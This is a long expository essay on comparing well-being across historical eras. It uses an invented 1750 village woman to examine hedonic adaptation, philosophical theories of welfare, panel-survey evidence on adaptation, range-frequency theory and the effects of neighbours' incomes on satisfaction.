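# Judging welfare across eras: adaptation, changing standards and the comparison of suffering

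## What changes when the standard for a good life changes?

Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. People judge it against a baseline, a standard of comparison such as their own past or their neighbours' lives, and baselines change over time. A house that seemed comfortable three centuries ago may seem uncomfortable today, and an illness that seemed tolerable then may seem intolerable now, so people from two periods can judge the same life in opposite ways. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and historians have all written about this problem, and some of the confusion arises because people mean different things when they say that standards have changed. An invented example helps to separate these meanings.

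Suppose a woman of forty-five lives in a village in 1750. She has had seven children and buried three. A back tooth has hurt on and off for six years, and on bad nights it keeps her awake. Most families she knows have lost children too, and few people her age have good teeth. When a traveller asks her how her life is, she says it is good.

Someone who finds this answer hard to accept might explain it by saying that people had different standards then. That could mean that the tooth and the deaths hurt her less than they would hurt a woman today. It could also mean that they hurt her just as much, but she used the word "good" for a life with that much pain in it. Or it could mean that people now find intolerable what people in 1750 let pass, which is a claim about observers rather than about her. Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and their moral consequences differ.

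### Feeling, rating and what observers accept

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, defines affect as a person's feelings or emotional states, usually at a particular point in time. Lasting pain may come to feel less bad over the years. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which a lasting change in circumstances comes to have less effect on how a person feels. If the woman's affect improved in this way, her life held less suffering than a list of its events suggests, and a historian who estimated the village's suffering from burial registers and decayed teeth would arrive at too high a figure. Adaptation could also affect who gets treated, because a healer with time for only one of two patients with equally bad teeth has a reason to treat the one in more pain, who might not be her.

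Her answer to the traveller, by contrast, is a life evaluation. The OECD uses the term for a reflective assessment of a life or some aspect of it; in surveys it is usually an overall rating from 0 to 10. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) discusses a common form of the question, which shows people a ladder whose top stands for "the best possible life for you" and whose bottom stands for the worst. The rungs have no unit like the metre or the kilogram, so the woman has to decide for herself what a seven is. If the meaning of the rungs shifts over time, which Prati and Senik call rescaling, the same seven can stand for different levels of welfare.

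Suppose that her experience is the same as a modern person's and only her rating of it differs. Then she is in just as much pain, and anyone who could relieve it has just as much reason to do so. It would be a serious mistake to infer from her rating of "good" that little was wrong. The mistake would also be systematic, because the people who had grown used to the worst conditions would seem to need the least help.

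A change in what observers accept does not change her feelings or her rating, but it does change the judgement of how people treated one another. A dentist today would be negligent if he left a patient for six years with a pain that he could easily treat, but nobody in a village without a dentist was negligent in that way. The stricter modern view may well be an improvement, but it does not make her suffering any worse than it was.

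The answer may differ among her hardships, because she may have grown used to the tooth but never to the deaths.

There are also more steps between the tooth and the woman's answer than the words "feeling" and "rating" suggest. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* that a person can sense a background noise without noticing it, notice it without judging it, and judge it annoying without saying so. The same is true of an ache. A neighbour who hears "it is nothing" cannot tell whether the woman no longer feels the tooth, no longer attends to it, has decided that it does not matter much, or simply does not complain. Klausen and colleagues give the example of older people who say "I am okay". On their reading, the phrase implies that the speaker is far from free of suffering but has the strength to deal with it and does not need much looking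 after, so it would mislead anyone who took it as a report of how the speaker feels.

They also discuss what psychologists call "mere relabeling", in which people come to describe themselves as doing well while nothing else about them changes. They think pure cases are probably rare, since a habit of describing oneself cheerfully tends to draw attention away from what is wrong. Similarly, a woman who comes to think that her life is going badly will probably feel worse as a result. The psychologists Kahneman and Riis hold that experienced and evaluated well-being are distinct "empirically as well as conceptually", but they also expect the two to be correlated. So how people rate their lives will seldom change entirely independently of how they feel.

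To call a life satisfactory is partly to say how well it is going and partly to say how well it has to go to be good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) argues that people's values leave the second question largely open, so a person with the same values might reasonably be content with a two out of ten or require a nine. High satisfaction across a whole country could then mean only that its people have very low standards. The entry also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude, yet believes he is worse off. His two judgments are consistent, and the village woman could likewise say that her life is good, mean it, and add that it would have been far better with seven living children.

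### What her contentment counts for

Latent welfare is how well off a person actually is, as distinct from the number she reports. Prati and Senik use "latent" for the satisfaction a person actually feels. Whether being well off involves more than feeling satisfied depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, and many later writers have followed the way Parfit (1984) set them out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*.

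Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured an experience chiefly by its duration and intensity. On this view, the woman's contentment matters to the extent that it is pleasant, and it must be weighed against six years of toothache and three bereavements. Her answer to the traveller is evidence of that balance, but she may have added it up wrongly or forgotten the worst nights.

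Parfit describes a variant on which a pain is worse the more the sufferer wants it to stop. On this variant, if the woman has truly stopped minding the ache, it has become less bad for her even if the sensation is as strong as ever. But if she minds it as much as before and has only stopped mentioning it, nothing has improved. To judge how much she suffers, an observer therefore has to ask how much she minds the ache as well as how strong it is.

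Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. The desired thing has to actually happen, not just seem to. A standard argument for the view uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experience she liked while she lay plugged into it. Many people think that such a life would lack something, and desire theorists can explain this by saying that she would not really do the things she wanted to do.

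If a good life depends on getting what one wants, the village woman's contentment is weaker evidence that her life went well than it seemed, because she presumably wanted her children to live about as strongly as she ever wanted anything. Parfit thinks it implausible that every desire counts, since a stranger's recovery would then benefit anyone who had once wished for it and never heard of it again. He considers a narrower version that counts only desires about one's own life. In one of his cases, an exile cannot communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowing, the narrower version does not count this as bad for him. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, it does, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not one. Similarly, the woman's wish that her children should live may not be wholly a desire about her own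 life, but her wish to raise them and grow old among them surely is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from early childhood. Offered the choice of staying in the monastery or working outside it as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of the other lives. He gets what he wants, but one of the other lives might have been better for him. Cases like this lead some desire theorists to ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. They also raise the wider question of whether adaptive preferences, which are shaped by narrow options, are a good guide to welfare at all.

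In a related approach, Parfit would count the preferences that a person would have had in the other lives open to her, so another life could have been better for her even if she is glad throughout her actual life to have the one she has. The restriction to lives "open to her" is important because marriage into a richer village may have been possible for the woman, but a life with modern dentistry was not.

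He also favours a version in which preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole, override the desires of particular moments. Even on this version, her answer need not override all the nights on which she wished the pain would stop, because someone can be content with her life and still prefer another. Taking her life as a whole, she would surely have preferred the same life without the tooth.

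Defenders of objective list theories, the remaining family, hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent, and that the bad things might include deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. On such a list, the woman does well as a mother, at least to her surviving children, and perhaps badly in knowledge if nobody taught her to read. Her contentment is at most one item on the list, and illiteracy would still be bad for her even if she were indifferent to books.

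Critics find this élitist, since it implies that some things are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being sets out, is a mixed theory on which knowledge or friendship benefits a person only when it also pleases her or satisfies a desire. The woman's own attitudes would then matter again, but they would still not be enough by themselves. Another reply is that a theory can be élitist and true. Moreover, a view about what is good for someone does not by itself give anybody the right to force it on her.

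All three accounts allow a life to be bad in places and good overall. Welfare can be very low on a night of toothache and much higher over forty-five years. Some philosophers also think that the order of events matters, so that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total welfare. The traveller asked about her life, and her true answer might be false if the question were about last night. A life can also be less good than a modern one without being bad. It is bad for the person living it only if it falls below the neutral level, at which it is neither good nor bad for her, and a life can fall far short of the best while staying well above that level.

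### Compared with what?

The woman's most readily available baseline is her own past. If she went hungry as a girl and now has enough to eat, her life is good compared with what it was. She can also compare herself with her contemporaries. She may count herself fortunate compared with a neighbour who has buried five children, but not compared with the miller's wife, who has lost none. Other baselines include what people once expected to have by now and what they think they deserve.

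A person can change the baseline she judges her life against without changing her mind about anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness gives the example of someone who is highly satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion. Neither judgement has to be a mistake, and neither has more authority than the other.

In answering the ladder question, the woman instead compares her life with the best life she thinks possible. What she puts on the top rung depends on what she has seen and heard of. It might be all seven children alive, a dry house and a second cow, but not antibiotics, which she has never heard of. Suppose the traveller tells her of a country where mothers hardly ever bury a child, and she believes him. The top of her ladder rises, and she may put herself on a lower rung than she would have chosen that morning, although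 her tooth and her family are just as they were. The news may have made her unhappy, or she may feel exactly as before and only be grading more strictly. We can't tell which from her new number, and Prati and Senik treat this ambiguity as a central difficulty in reading happiness surveys over long periods.

Finally, one can ask what could feasibly have been done. Suppose that a barber in the market town would have pulled the tooth for a few pence, and that her husband refused to pay. Then he could have spared her six years of pain with the means of 1750, and it makes sense to blame him. But no one wronged her by failing to give her a painless filling, because no one could have done so. The same distinction applies if one of the three children died in a hungry winter while the landlord's barn was full and another died of an infection that nobody could then treat. The two deaths may have been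 equally terrible for the child and for the mother, but only the first gives grounds for complaint against a neighbour.

Feasibility is therefore a baseline for judging conduct, but a poor one for judging welfare. The lack of a remedy does not make a pain milder, unless knowing that nothing can be done makes it easier to bear. That knowledge may have helped her, and a pain may also be harder to bear when the sufferer knows that a better-placed person would not have it. These would be differences in what people feel, so they have to be established by evidence about feelings and cannot be inferred merely from whether a remedy existed.

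An observer from a later century has his own baselines, which he usually leaves unstated. "Her life was hard" is true if he is comparing her with mothers in a rich country today, but may be false if he is comparing her with the women in the next house. Two people who seem to disagree about her may only be making different comparisons. But some questions about her life don't depend on these comparisons. How much her tooth hurt on a given night, for example, has the same answer whichever century the person asking comes from.

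## How far do people adapt to good and bad circumstances?

Psychologists and economists have followed many people through lasting changes in their circumstances. Their results give some idea of how far the village woman might have adapted to her toothache by its sixth year, though nobody can now measure how much it hurt.

Much of this research responds to a theory that the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971. They suggested that people judge each new experience against a level set by their earlier ones, and that this level soon catches up with any lasting change. A family that moves to a larger house enjoys the extra room until they get used to it, and then only an even larger house would please them. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill, because aspirations rise with circumstances and felt happiness returns to where it began. Their theory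 predicts that the unhappiness caused by misfortune fades in the same way.

They drew some odd conclusions from the theory. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) quotes their view that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything that happens to such a person later is better than what they are used to. The theory also implied that no government could make its people happier for long. If it held for toothache, the woman would have been back in her usual mood long before the traveller arrived, whether or not her tooth still hurt.

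### The lottery winners and the accident victims

In the best-known test, from 1978, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people who had recently become paraplegic or quadriplegic in an accident, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

The paralysed accident victims in the study were significantly less happy than the controls. The paper said only that they were happier than "might have been expected", because their average lay above the middle of the scale. Many later writers nevertheless took the study to show that people get over almost anything, and some retellings have the paralysed people as happy as everyone else. Diener, Lucas and Scollon, in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), calculated the gap between the two groups as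 about 0.75 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from one another. If happiness ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average accident victim below roughly three quarters of the controls, and most psychologists would call it large.

An average above the midpoint of the scale also shows less than it seems to, because most people rate themselves above it. In the World Values Survey, which draws samples from many countries, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. If paralysed people do better than outsiders expect, the outsiders forecast badly, which is a different finding from adaptation.

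The result for the winners is also weak because, with 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. It also didn't measure how happy the winners or the accident victims were before these events. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that this is a general problem with comparing groups after an event, since people's personalities and earlier happiness partly predict what happens to them. To find out whether someone has adapted, a researcher needs to have asked the same person before and after the event.

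### What could make an effect fade

Brickman and Campbell took their mechanism from research on the senses. Harry Helson, a psychologist of perception, had studied how people judge weights, and found that someone who has been lifting light objects will call a medium one heavy. He called the level that feels neutral the adaptation level. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a common version of the theory in which recent experience counts for more than distant experience:

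AL(t) = a × X(t − 1) + (1 − a) × AL(t − 1)

Here X is the condition a person is in, AL is the adaptation level, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly AL changes. How good or bad the person feels depends on the difference between X and AL. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a one-week example with *a* set to one half. In the table below, X could be the number of encyclopedias a salesman sells each day, after a long period of selling three a day.

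| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (X) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level (AL) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling (X − AL) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A salesman is pleased to make five sales on Tuesday. On Wednesday he makes twelve, which raises the level he is used to, so five sales on Friday disappoint him. By Sunday he is nearly used to five again and hardly minds.

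As it stands, the formula implies that an ordinary meal gives no pleasure to anyone who eats well, which is plainly false. Frederick and Loewenstein therefore suggest adding a constant, *c*, for how good or bad an experience is in itself, so that the feeling becomes *c* plus the effect of the difference. Pizza would have a large positive constant, while an exam mark would have a small one because students judge marks mainly by comparison.

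The formula, which takes a weighted average of past years, accounts less well for memory. Frederick and Loewenstein mention Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes when they fled the 1917 revolution. Their memoirs suggest that they felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing what they had with what they had once owned. Under the formula, their old wealth would have faded from the comparison within a decade or two.

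A feeling can also weaken because the person becomes less sensitive altogether, which Frederick and Loewenstein call desensitisation. They use the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell to show how this differs from a fall in adaptation level. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. Either change would make him less wretched. If his adaptation level fell, he would want the larger cell more than before, but if he became desensitised, he would not care much which cell he got. In the village woman's case, she would still feel a worse night than usual as keenly as ever if her adaptation level had fallen, but less keenly if she had become desensitised.

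Set-point theory is a separate account, based on the person instead of her past conditions. On this view, each of us has a level of happiness to which we return after good and bad events. The level differs between people and is usually above neutral. The term comes from the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who estimated from twins in 1996 that genes account for about 80% of the differences in the stable part of people's happiness. The figure leaves out the part of happiness that fluctuates, though readers often took it to mean that circumstances hardly matter. Luhmann and Intelisano put the average estimate at 30% to 40% for well-being measured at one time. They also note that such estimates depend on how varied people's surroundings are. Where people all live in much the same way, genes will account for more of the differences, even if changing that way of life would affect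 everybody.

The theory also treats happiness as one thing with one resting level, but the data do not support this. In an Australian panel that Diener and colleagues analysed, people's negative feelings correlated at 0.48 with their negative feelings eight years later, while the correlation for positive feelings was only 0.23. So a tendency to feel bad may be a fairly lasting trait, more so than a tendency to feel good.

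Other explanations concern people's attention and goals. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example, someone who can no longer play tennis may take up Scrabble, and then the loss of mobility affects him less. He may also keep busy to avoid thinking about it. Klausen and colleagues count at least eight explanations of adaptation in the literature, among them changed aspirations, new priorities and norms of modesty or gratitude. They complain that researchers have treated getting used to unemployment or wealth like getting used to bright light. "Adaptation" now means both the return of measured well-being to its earlier level and the process behind that return, and very different processes can lead to the same return.

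One of the processes on their list is avoiding the thing that hurts, or having relatives or carers keep it away. A man who moves house to escape a noisy road may be as content as he was before the road opened, without having got used to noise. This matters when comparing periods. A paralysed person today may recover much of her earlier satisfaction with the help of a wheelchair, a pension and a ramp at the front door, but that does not show that paralysis was bearable for someone who had none of these.

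### Following the same people for years

Since the 1980s, large household surveys have questioned the same people year after year. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, on which much of this work relies, people rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, so the results measure life evaluation more than affect. Because the survey also reaches people before an event happens to them, researchers can compare their satisfaction before and after it, which the 1978 study could not do.

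Lucas used two such panels to study disability. He could follow 679 people in one panel for about seven years on either side of the onset of disability, and 272 people in the other for a shorter time. Diener and colleagues report that satisfaction dropped by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. People certified as 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level, a bigger gap than the one between Brickman's accident victims and controls.

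Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, were more optimistic, estimating that people adapt to between 30% and 50% of the effect of a disability, depending on how severe it is. So if a disability first lowered someone's satisfaction by a full point, it would still lower it by 0.5 to 0.7 points once she had adapted. They used fixed-effects equations, which compare each person's answers in different years, so that lasting differences in temperament cancel out. Their data came from one of the two panels that Lucas had used, so the disagreement must come largely from how they modelled the answers. Neither they nor Lucas found a full return to earlier satisfaction. Prati and Senik add that rescaling could explain part of the recovery, because a disabled person may come to mean something different by a score of seven.

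Averages for "disability" also cover very different conditions. Poole (2022), who studied people of working age in Britain between 2009 and 2018, found that severity mattered most. He measured it by counting the areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulty. Even short-term disabilities, if severe, lowered satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the year they began.

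The evidence on other events is harder to summarise because researchers using the same German panel reached different conclusions. Diener and colleagues report that widowed people took about eight years to recover, and even then not quite completely. People who divorced or lost their jobs also stayed below their earlier level for a long time, and some of the loss from unemployment persisted even after people found new work. In his review of these results, *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas names divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability as events that bring lasting changes.

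*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) examined twenty years of the German survey and could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or layoff. The exception was unemployment, to which men showed little sign of adapting. Otherwise, the patterns for men and women were very similar.

The same four researchers had also written the gloomier papers on widowhood and unemployment, so the difference is not a disagreement between rival groups. Part of it arises because a study that cannot reject full recovery may also be unable to reject a recovery that stops somewhat short, especially when few people remain in the sample many years after the event. The starting point also matters, because satisfaction often falls before the event itself, as when a husband is dying or a marriage is breaking up. If researchers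 treat the last year before the event as normal, people have less to recover. Clark and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the effect of each event in the years before it as well as after. Lucas's study of divorce used a stricter test, whether people returned to the level of satisfaction they had before they married. Overall, most of the pain of widowhood seems to fade from life evaluations within a decade, but the evidence does not settle whether all of it does.

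The studies agree that people become more satisfied around the time of their wedding and then drift back. Lucas told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that they were back at their original level within two years.

People seem to adapt to poverty more as they do to unemployment than as they do to widowhood. In a 2016 study of almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012, the economists Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi found that people's satisfaction fell when they became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. This directly challenges the treadmill theory, which implies that people who have been poor for several years should mind it much less than the newly poor.

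Evidence from large lottery wins also contradicts the treadmill theory, once the sample is big enough. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Because winners are drawn at random, they could be matched with players who had a similar chance of winning, which avoids the doubts about the 1978 comparison. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than the matched players, and the difference lasted for more than a decade without shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The money seems to have lastingly improved how winners judged their lives, especially their finances, but to have had less effect on how they felt from day to day.

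In a randomised study among some of the poorest people in Latin America, gains in life satisfaction faded much faster. A charity was giving simple prefabricated houses to slum families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, and a lottery decided who got one because there were not enough for everyone. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga reported in 2018 that families who received a house became substantially more satisfied with their lives than those who did not. On average eight months later, 60% of that gain had disappeared.

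This is the best evidence for the treadmill, because the design rules out most rival explanations and housing is a basic need. But 40% of the gain in reported satisfaction remained, and the houses were still as dry and warm as before. A family that sleeps better under a sound roof benefits every night, even if its members no longer think of the roof when an interviewer asks how satisfied they are with their lives.

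These figures are averages, and individuals vary widely. Diener and colleagues report that over 17 years of the German panel, 24% of people ended up at a significantly different level of satisfaction from where they had started, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more. A flat average can hide people who never recover and others who were hardly affected.

### What people get used to least

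The panels show the least adaptation to severe disability, long unemployment and poverty. Unlike a one-day event such as a wedding, these conditions keep causing problems. An unemployed man has to explain himself to every new acquaintance, and a poor family has to find the rent every month. These repeated problems may keep satisfaction down more than the original change does. The panels do not test this directly, but some older studies of smaller hardships are consistent with it.

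People do not always adapt to noise. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study that questioned residents four months and sixteen months after a highway had opened nearby. They were just as irritated the second time, and the share who had given up hope of adjusting had risen from 30% to 52%. First-year students found the noise of their dormitory more annoying at the end of the year than at the beginning. Psychologists call this kind of growing response sensitisation, and it contradicts the idea that people get used to anything constant.

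Adaptation to prison is more surprising, since prison is meant to be unpleasant. Most of the studies in the same review found that prisoners adjust considerably after a hard start, with less stress, better sleep and less boredom. American soldiers in Vietnam coped with solitary confinement for as long as six years. Prisoners seem to find confinement harder again near the end of a sentence, even though the cell is the same, presumably because they have begun to compare it with the freedom they expect. If so, part of what they had got used to was having no prospect of a better life.

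People with illnesses that get steadily worse, such as multiple sclerosis or rheumatoid arthritis, also show less adaptation than people with stable injuries. Frederick and Loewenstein warn against concluding that these patients do not adapt. A patient who feels the same as last year even though her hands are worse has adapted a good deal. If she feels worse, she may still have adapted, but more slowly than the illness advanced. An untreated bad tooth tends to get worse too, so the village woman might have been in this position.

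In an experiment on pain discussed in the same paper, army veterans put a finger in water at 48 degrees Celsius. Those with more severe past injuries waited 10.1 seconds on average before they called it painful, compared with 4.7 seconds for the less severely injured, and they kept the finger in for 58 seconds instead of 27. This suggests that severe pain in the past had made new pain milder, but the badly injured men may only have had stricter ideas about what counts as pain and how much of it a man should put up with. The experiment also tested a new pain in people with old injuries, so it doesn't show whether a single pain that lasts for years gets milder.

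Adaptation may have limits because some needs do not adjust. In *Is Happiness Relative?* the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues that contentment depends largely on how life compares with people's standards of how it should be, which they acquire and can change, but that how people feel depends partly on whether they meet basic biological and psychological needs. These needs are innate and do not adjust to every condition. This would explain why newly-weds drift back to their earlier satisfaction while people in poverty stay below theirs. It fits the Swedish lottery winners less well, because their gain also lasted, even though the money probably met no basic need in a country as rich as Sweden. The explanation is more convincing for hunger, cold or isolation.

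### Growing used to a condition and being born into it

Almost everyone in these studies remembers living in different circumstances, as a widow remembers being married and a paralysed man remembers walking. The studies therefore show what happens when a condition begins or ends partway through life, but not how it affects someone who has never been without it.

The formula for the adaptation level makes the difference clear. If someone's condition has been the same since birth, her adaptation level has always matched it, so she has nothing to get used to. Without the constant *c*, the formula would imply that people feel neutral about any lifelong condition, even continual hunger, which hardly anyone believes. With the constant, how they feel depends on its value, which cannot be estimated from the panels. Suppose that ten years after an accident, a man is still less satisfied than he was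 before it. His condition may be bad in itself, or, like the Russian émigrés, he may still be comparing his life with the one he lost. Only the first problem would also affect someone born with the same impairment.

People who have known only bad circumstances may suffer less than people who fall into them later, but they can also suffer more. An adult who becomes poor at forty still has her schooling, her friends and her health, and she may know how people get out of poverty. A child who has never had enough to eat may grow up weaker, whether or not she thinks her hunger is unusual. People born into a condition also have no earlier level of satisfaction to compare with their current one. If their satisfaction stays the same for thirty years, the condition could have done them no harm or harmed them steadily from the start, and researchers who look only for changes could not tell which.

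Comparisons between countries address the question a little more directly, since most people have spent their whole lives in one country. Diener and colleagues give figures from the early 1980s for affect balance, which is pleasant feelings minus unpleasant ones on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was 2.33 in Canada and 2.23 in the United States, but 0.72 in India and 0.33 in Russia. Conditions in these countries had been much the same for years, so differences this large should not have appeared if people fully adapted to what they were used to. Diener and colleagues also note that a country's level of wealth strongly predicts its well-being, while changes in its wealth have inconsistent effects, which is the reverse of what a pure theory of adaptation would predict.

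Still, countries differ in many ways besides their living conditions, including how openly people talk about their feelings. West Germany was far richer than China at the time, but their scores were almost identical, at 1.45 and 1.46. India's average was low compared with other countries' but still above neutral, and so were most of the people in studies of the Maasai in Africa, the Inughuit of Greenland and the Amish. The comparisons are evidence against complete adaptation to lifelong conditions, but they can't show how much a particular hardship, such as cold or hunger, contributes to the difference.

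Some of the village woman's hardships began during her life, and others she was born into. Her tooth went bad when she was thirty-nine, so she could remember eating without pain, and the studies of people who fall ill as adults apply fairly well. They apply much less to the smoke and damp of a house like the one she was born in. The deaths of her three children are a mixed case. She had always lived among families who lost children and would have known that she might lose some of hers, but each death was still a change in her life, as it would be in anyone's.

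## What sets people's expectations, and how do they rise?

Theories of adaptation explain how a person's own past shapes her expectations, but other people's lives shape them too. The village woman knew that children die because she had seen it happen in other houses. Two women with the same past may expect different things because they know different people.

### Judging a case against the other cases one knows

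The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory of how people turn the cases they know into a judgement. According to his range-frequency theory, they consider how far a case lies between the worst and the best they know, and also how many of the known cases are worse. The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the case's position in the range, from 0 for the worst known case to 1 for the best. F is its rank, measured here as the proportion of other known cases that are worse. *Utility versus pleasure* (Parducci, 2011) sets the weight *w* at one half, so range and rank count equally.

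Suppose a family goes short of food on twenty days one winter. The mother knows how five other families fared and judges her own winter against theirs. The table gives invented figures for two eras, with her family in bold.

| Era | Hungry days in the six families | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60, 50, 40, 30, **20**, 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Later | 40, **20**, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

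In the earlier era, her winter lies two thirds of the way from the worst to the best, and four of the five other families had a harder time. In the later era, only one did. She would rate the same twenty hungry days about seven out of ten in the earlier era and three or four in the later one. If the family with forty hungry days moved away and she forgot about them, her winter would become the worst she knew of, and her rating would fall to zero.

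Parducci tested the theory by letting two groups of students win small sums of money. Both groups won an average of 14 cents each time, but one group's wins were mostly near the top of the range on offer and the other's were mostly near the bottom. The first group's ratings were more than one point higher on a seven-point scale. If people compared each win only with the average, the two groups should have been about equally pleased overall.

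The formula predicts this. In any set of cases, the average rank is 0.50. The first group could win between 1 and 21 cents, and their average win was 0.65 of the way up that range. The formula therefore predicts an average judgement midway between 0.50 and 0.65, or about 0.58. For the other group, it predicts 0.42. After Parducci converted the students' ratings to the same scale, both predictions were within 0.005 of them.

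If one of the 21-cent wins becomes a 30-cent win, the first group gets more money, but the formula predicts less pleasure because all the other wins now lie lower in the range. Similarly, a few very good lives could make ordinary lives seem worse to the people living them, even if nobody had lost anything. In a period when nearly everyone was close to the best life they knew of, people could have been contented with lives we would find very hard. Parducci calls comparisons between ways of life more speculative than his experiments, since nobody can control what people outside a laboratory compare their lives with.

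He also concedes that it is hard to tell whether ratings of pleasantness show how much pleasure people feel. So the formula may describe how miserable the mother was in each era, or only how she rated her winter.

People seem to divide up a range even when they are not judging anything as good or bad. Prati and Senik describe a 1988 experiment in which people matched ages to labels running from "young" to "old". The participants split the years into five equal stretches of about fifteen years, up to the longest life they could expect at the time. If that is how people use such words, "old" will start later where people live longer, even if attitudes to ageing are the same.

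Researchers disagree more about the role of rank. In 2021, Putnam-Farr and Morewedge found no significant effect of rank on people's satisfaction with their salaries, and argued that people compare their pay with the group's average and its highest or lowest salary. A reply, *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, objects that these studies were not designed to test the effect of rank powerfully.

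### Other people's earnings

Income is a convenient baseline to study because researchers can often find out what someone's neighbours or colleagues earn. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' answers about their well-being to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with better-paid neighbours said they were less happy. He estimated that a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered reported happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income.

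Luttmer had several measures of well-being and behaviour for the same people at different times, and he concluded that a different definition of happiness among people with rich neighbours did not explain the association. If he is right, the neighbours' money affected how people felt as well as how they rated their lives.

The effect of richer neighbours on well-being may depend on how near they live. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) finds, using Gallup surveys of Americans, that people's well-being was higher when the typical income in their postcode was higher, but lower when the typical income in the wider metropolitan area was higher. Rich neighbours pay for better schools and parks, which might outweigh any envy, while rich people across the city mostly push up prices. In a Dutch study by Peter Kuhn and others, people whose neighbours had won a lottery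 were no less happy as a result, though some bought a new car themselves.

Comparisons between areas also leave room for doubt because people choose where to live. An experiment at the University of California avoided this problem. In 2008, the *Sacramento Bee*, a newspaper, put the salaries of California's state employees online. Card, Mas and colleagues (*Inequality at Work*, 2012) e-mailed a random selection of employees at three campuses to tell them about the website. A few days later they surveyed all the employees there, including those who had not received the e-mail. The e-mail raised the share of people who had used the site from about 19% to almost half.

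Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, by a tenth of a standard deviation, when they learned that their colleagues earned more, even though the news could suggest that their own pay might rise. The share of them who said they were "very likely" to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Employees above the median became no more satisfied. Most of the effect came from the worst-paid quarter of each department, and rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap, which supports the rank part of Parducci's theory.

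A tenth of a standard deviation is small, but the e-mail prompted only a minority of recipients to visit the site. If it affected only them, its effect on them was about 3.6 times as large, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The study's main weakness is that only about one in five employees answered the survey. The e-mail reduced the response rate further, but an e-mail about a website that listed only top administrators' pay reduced it by a similar amount. The news about colleagues' pay was therefore probably not the reason fewer people responded.

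The change in people's plans also makes it unlikely that they had only started to rate their jobs more strictly. Someone who feels the same about her job as before, but rates it more strictly, has no new reason to leave.

Norway's tax records were already public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so anyone could look up a neighbour's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare the gap in well-being between richer and poorer people before and after the change. The gap in happiness grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%, although online access had changed only what people knew about incomes. The wider gap does not by itself show whether poorer people had become less happy or richer people happier.

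People in these studies tended to compare themselves with those close to them. Among the employees at the Los Angeles campus who first used the salary site because of the e-mail, 87% looked up colleagues in their own department and only about a quarter looked up the university's best-known employees. The village woman probably also compared herself more with the miller's wife than with the queen. If comparisons are mostly local, great inequality between classes may have troubled people less than smaller differences within a village, and a general rise in living standards will increase a family's satisfaction less than the same rise for that family alone.

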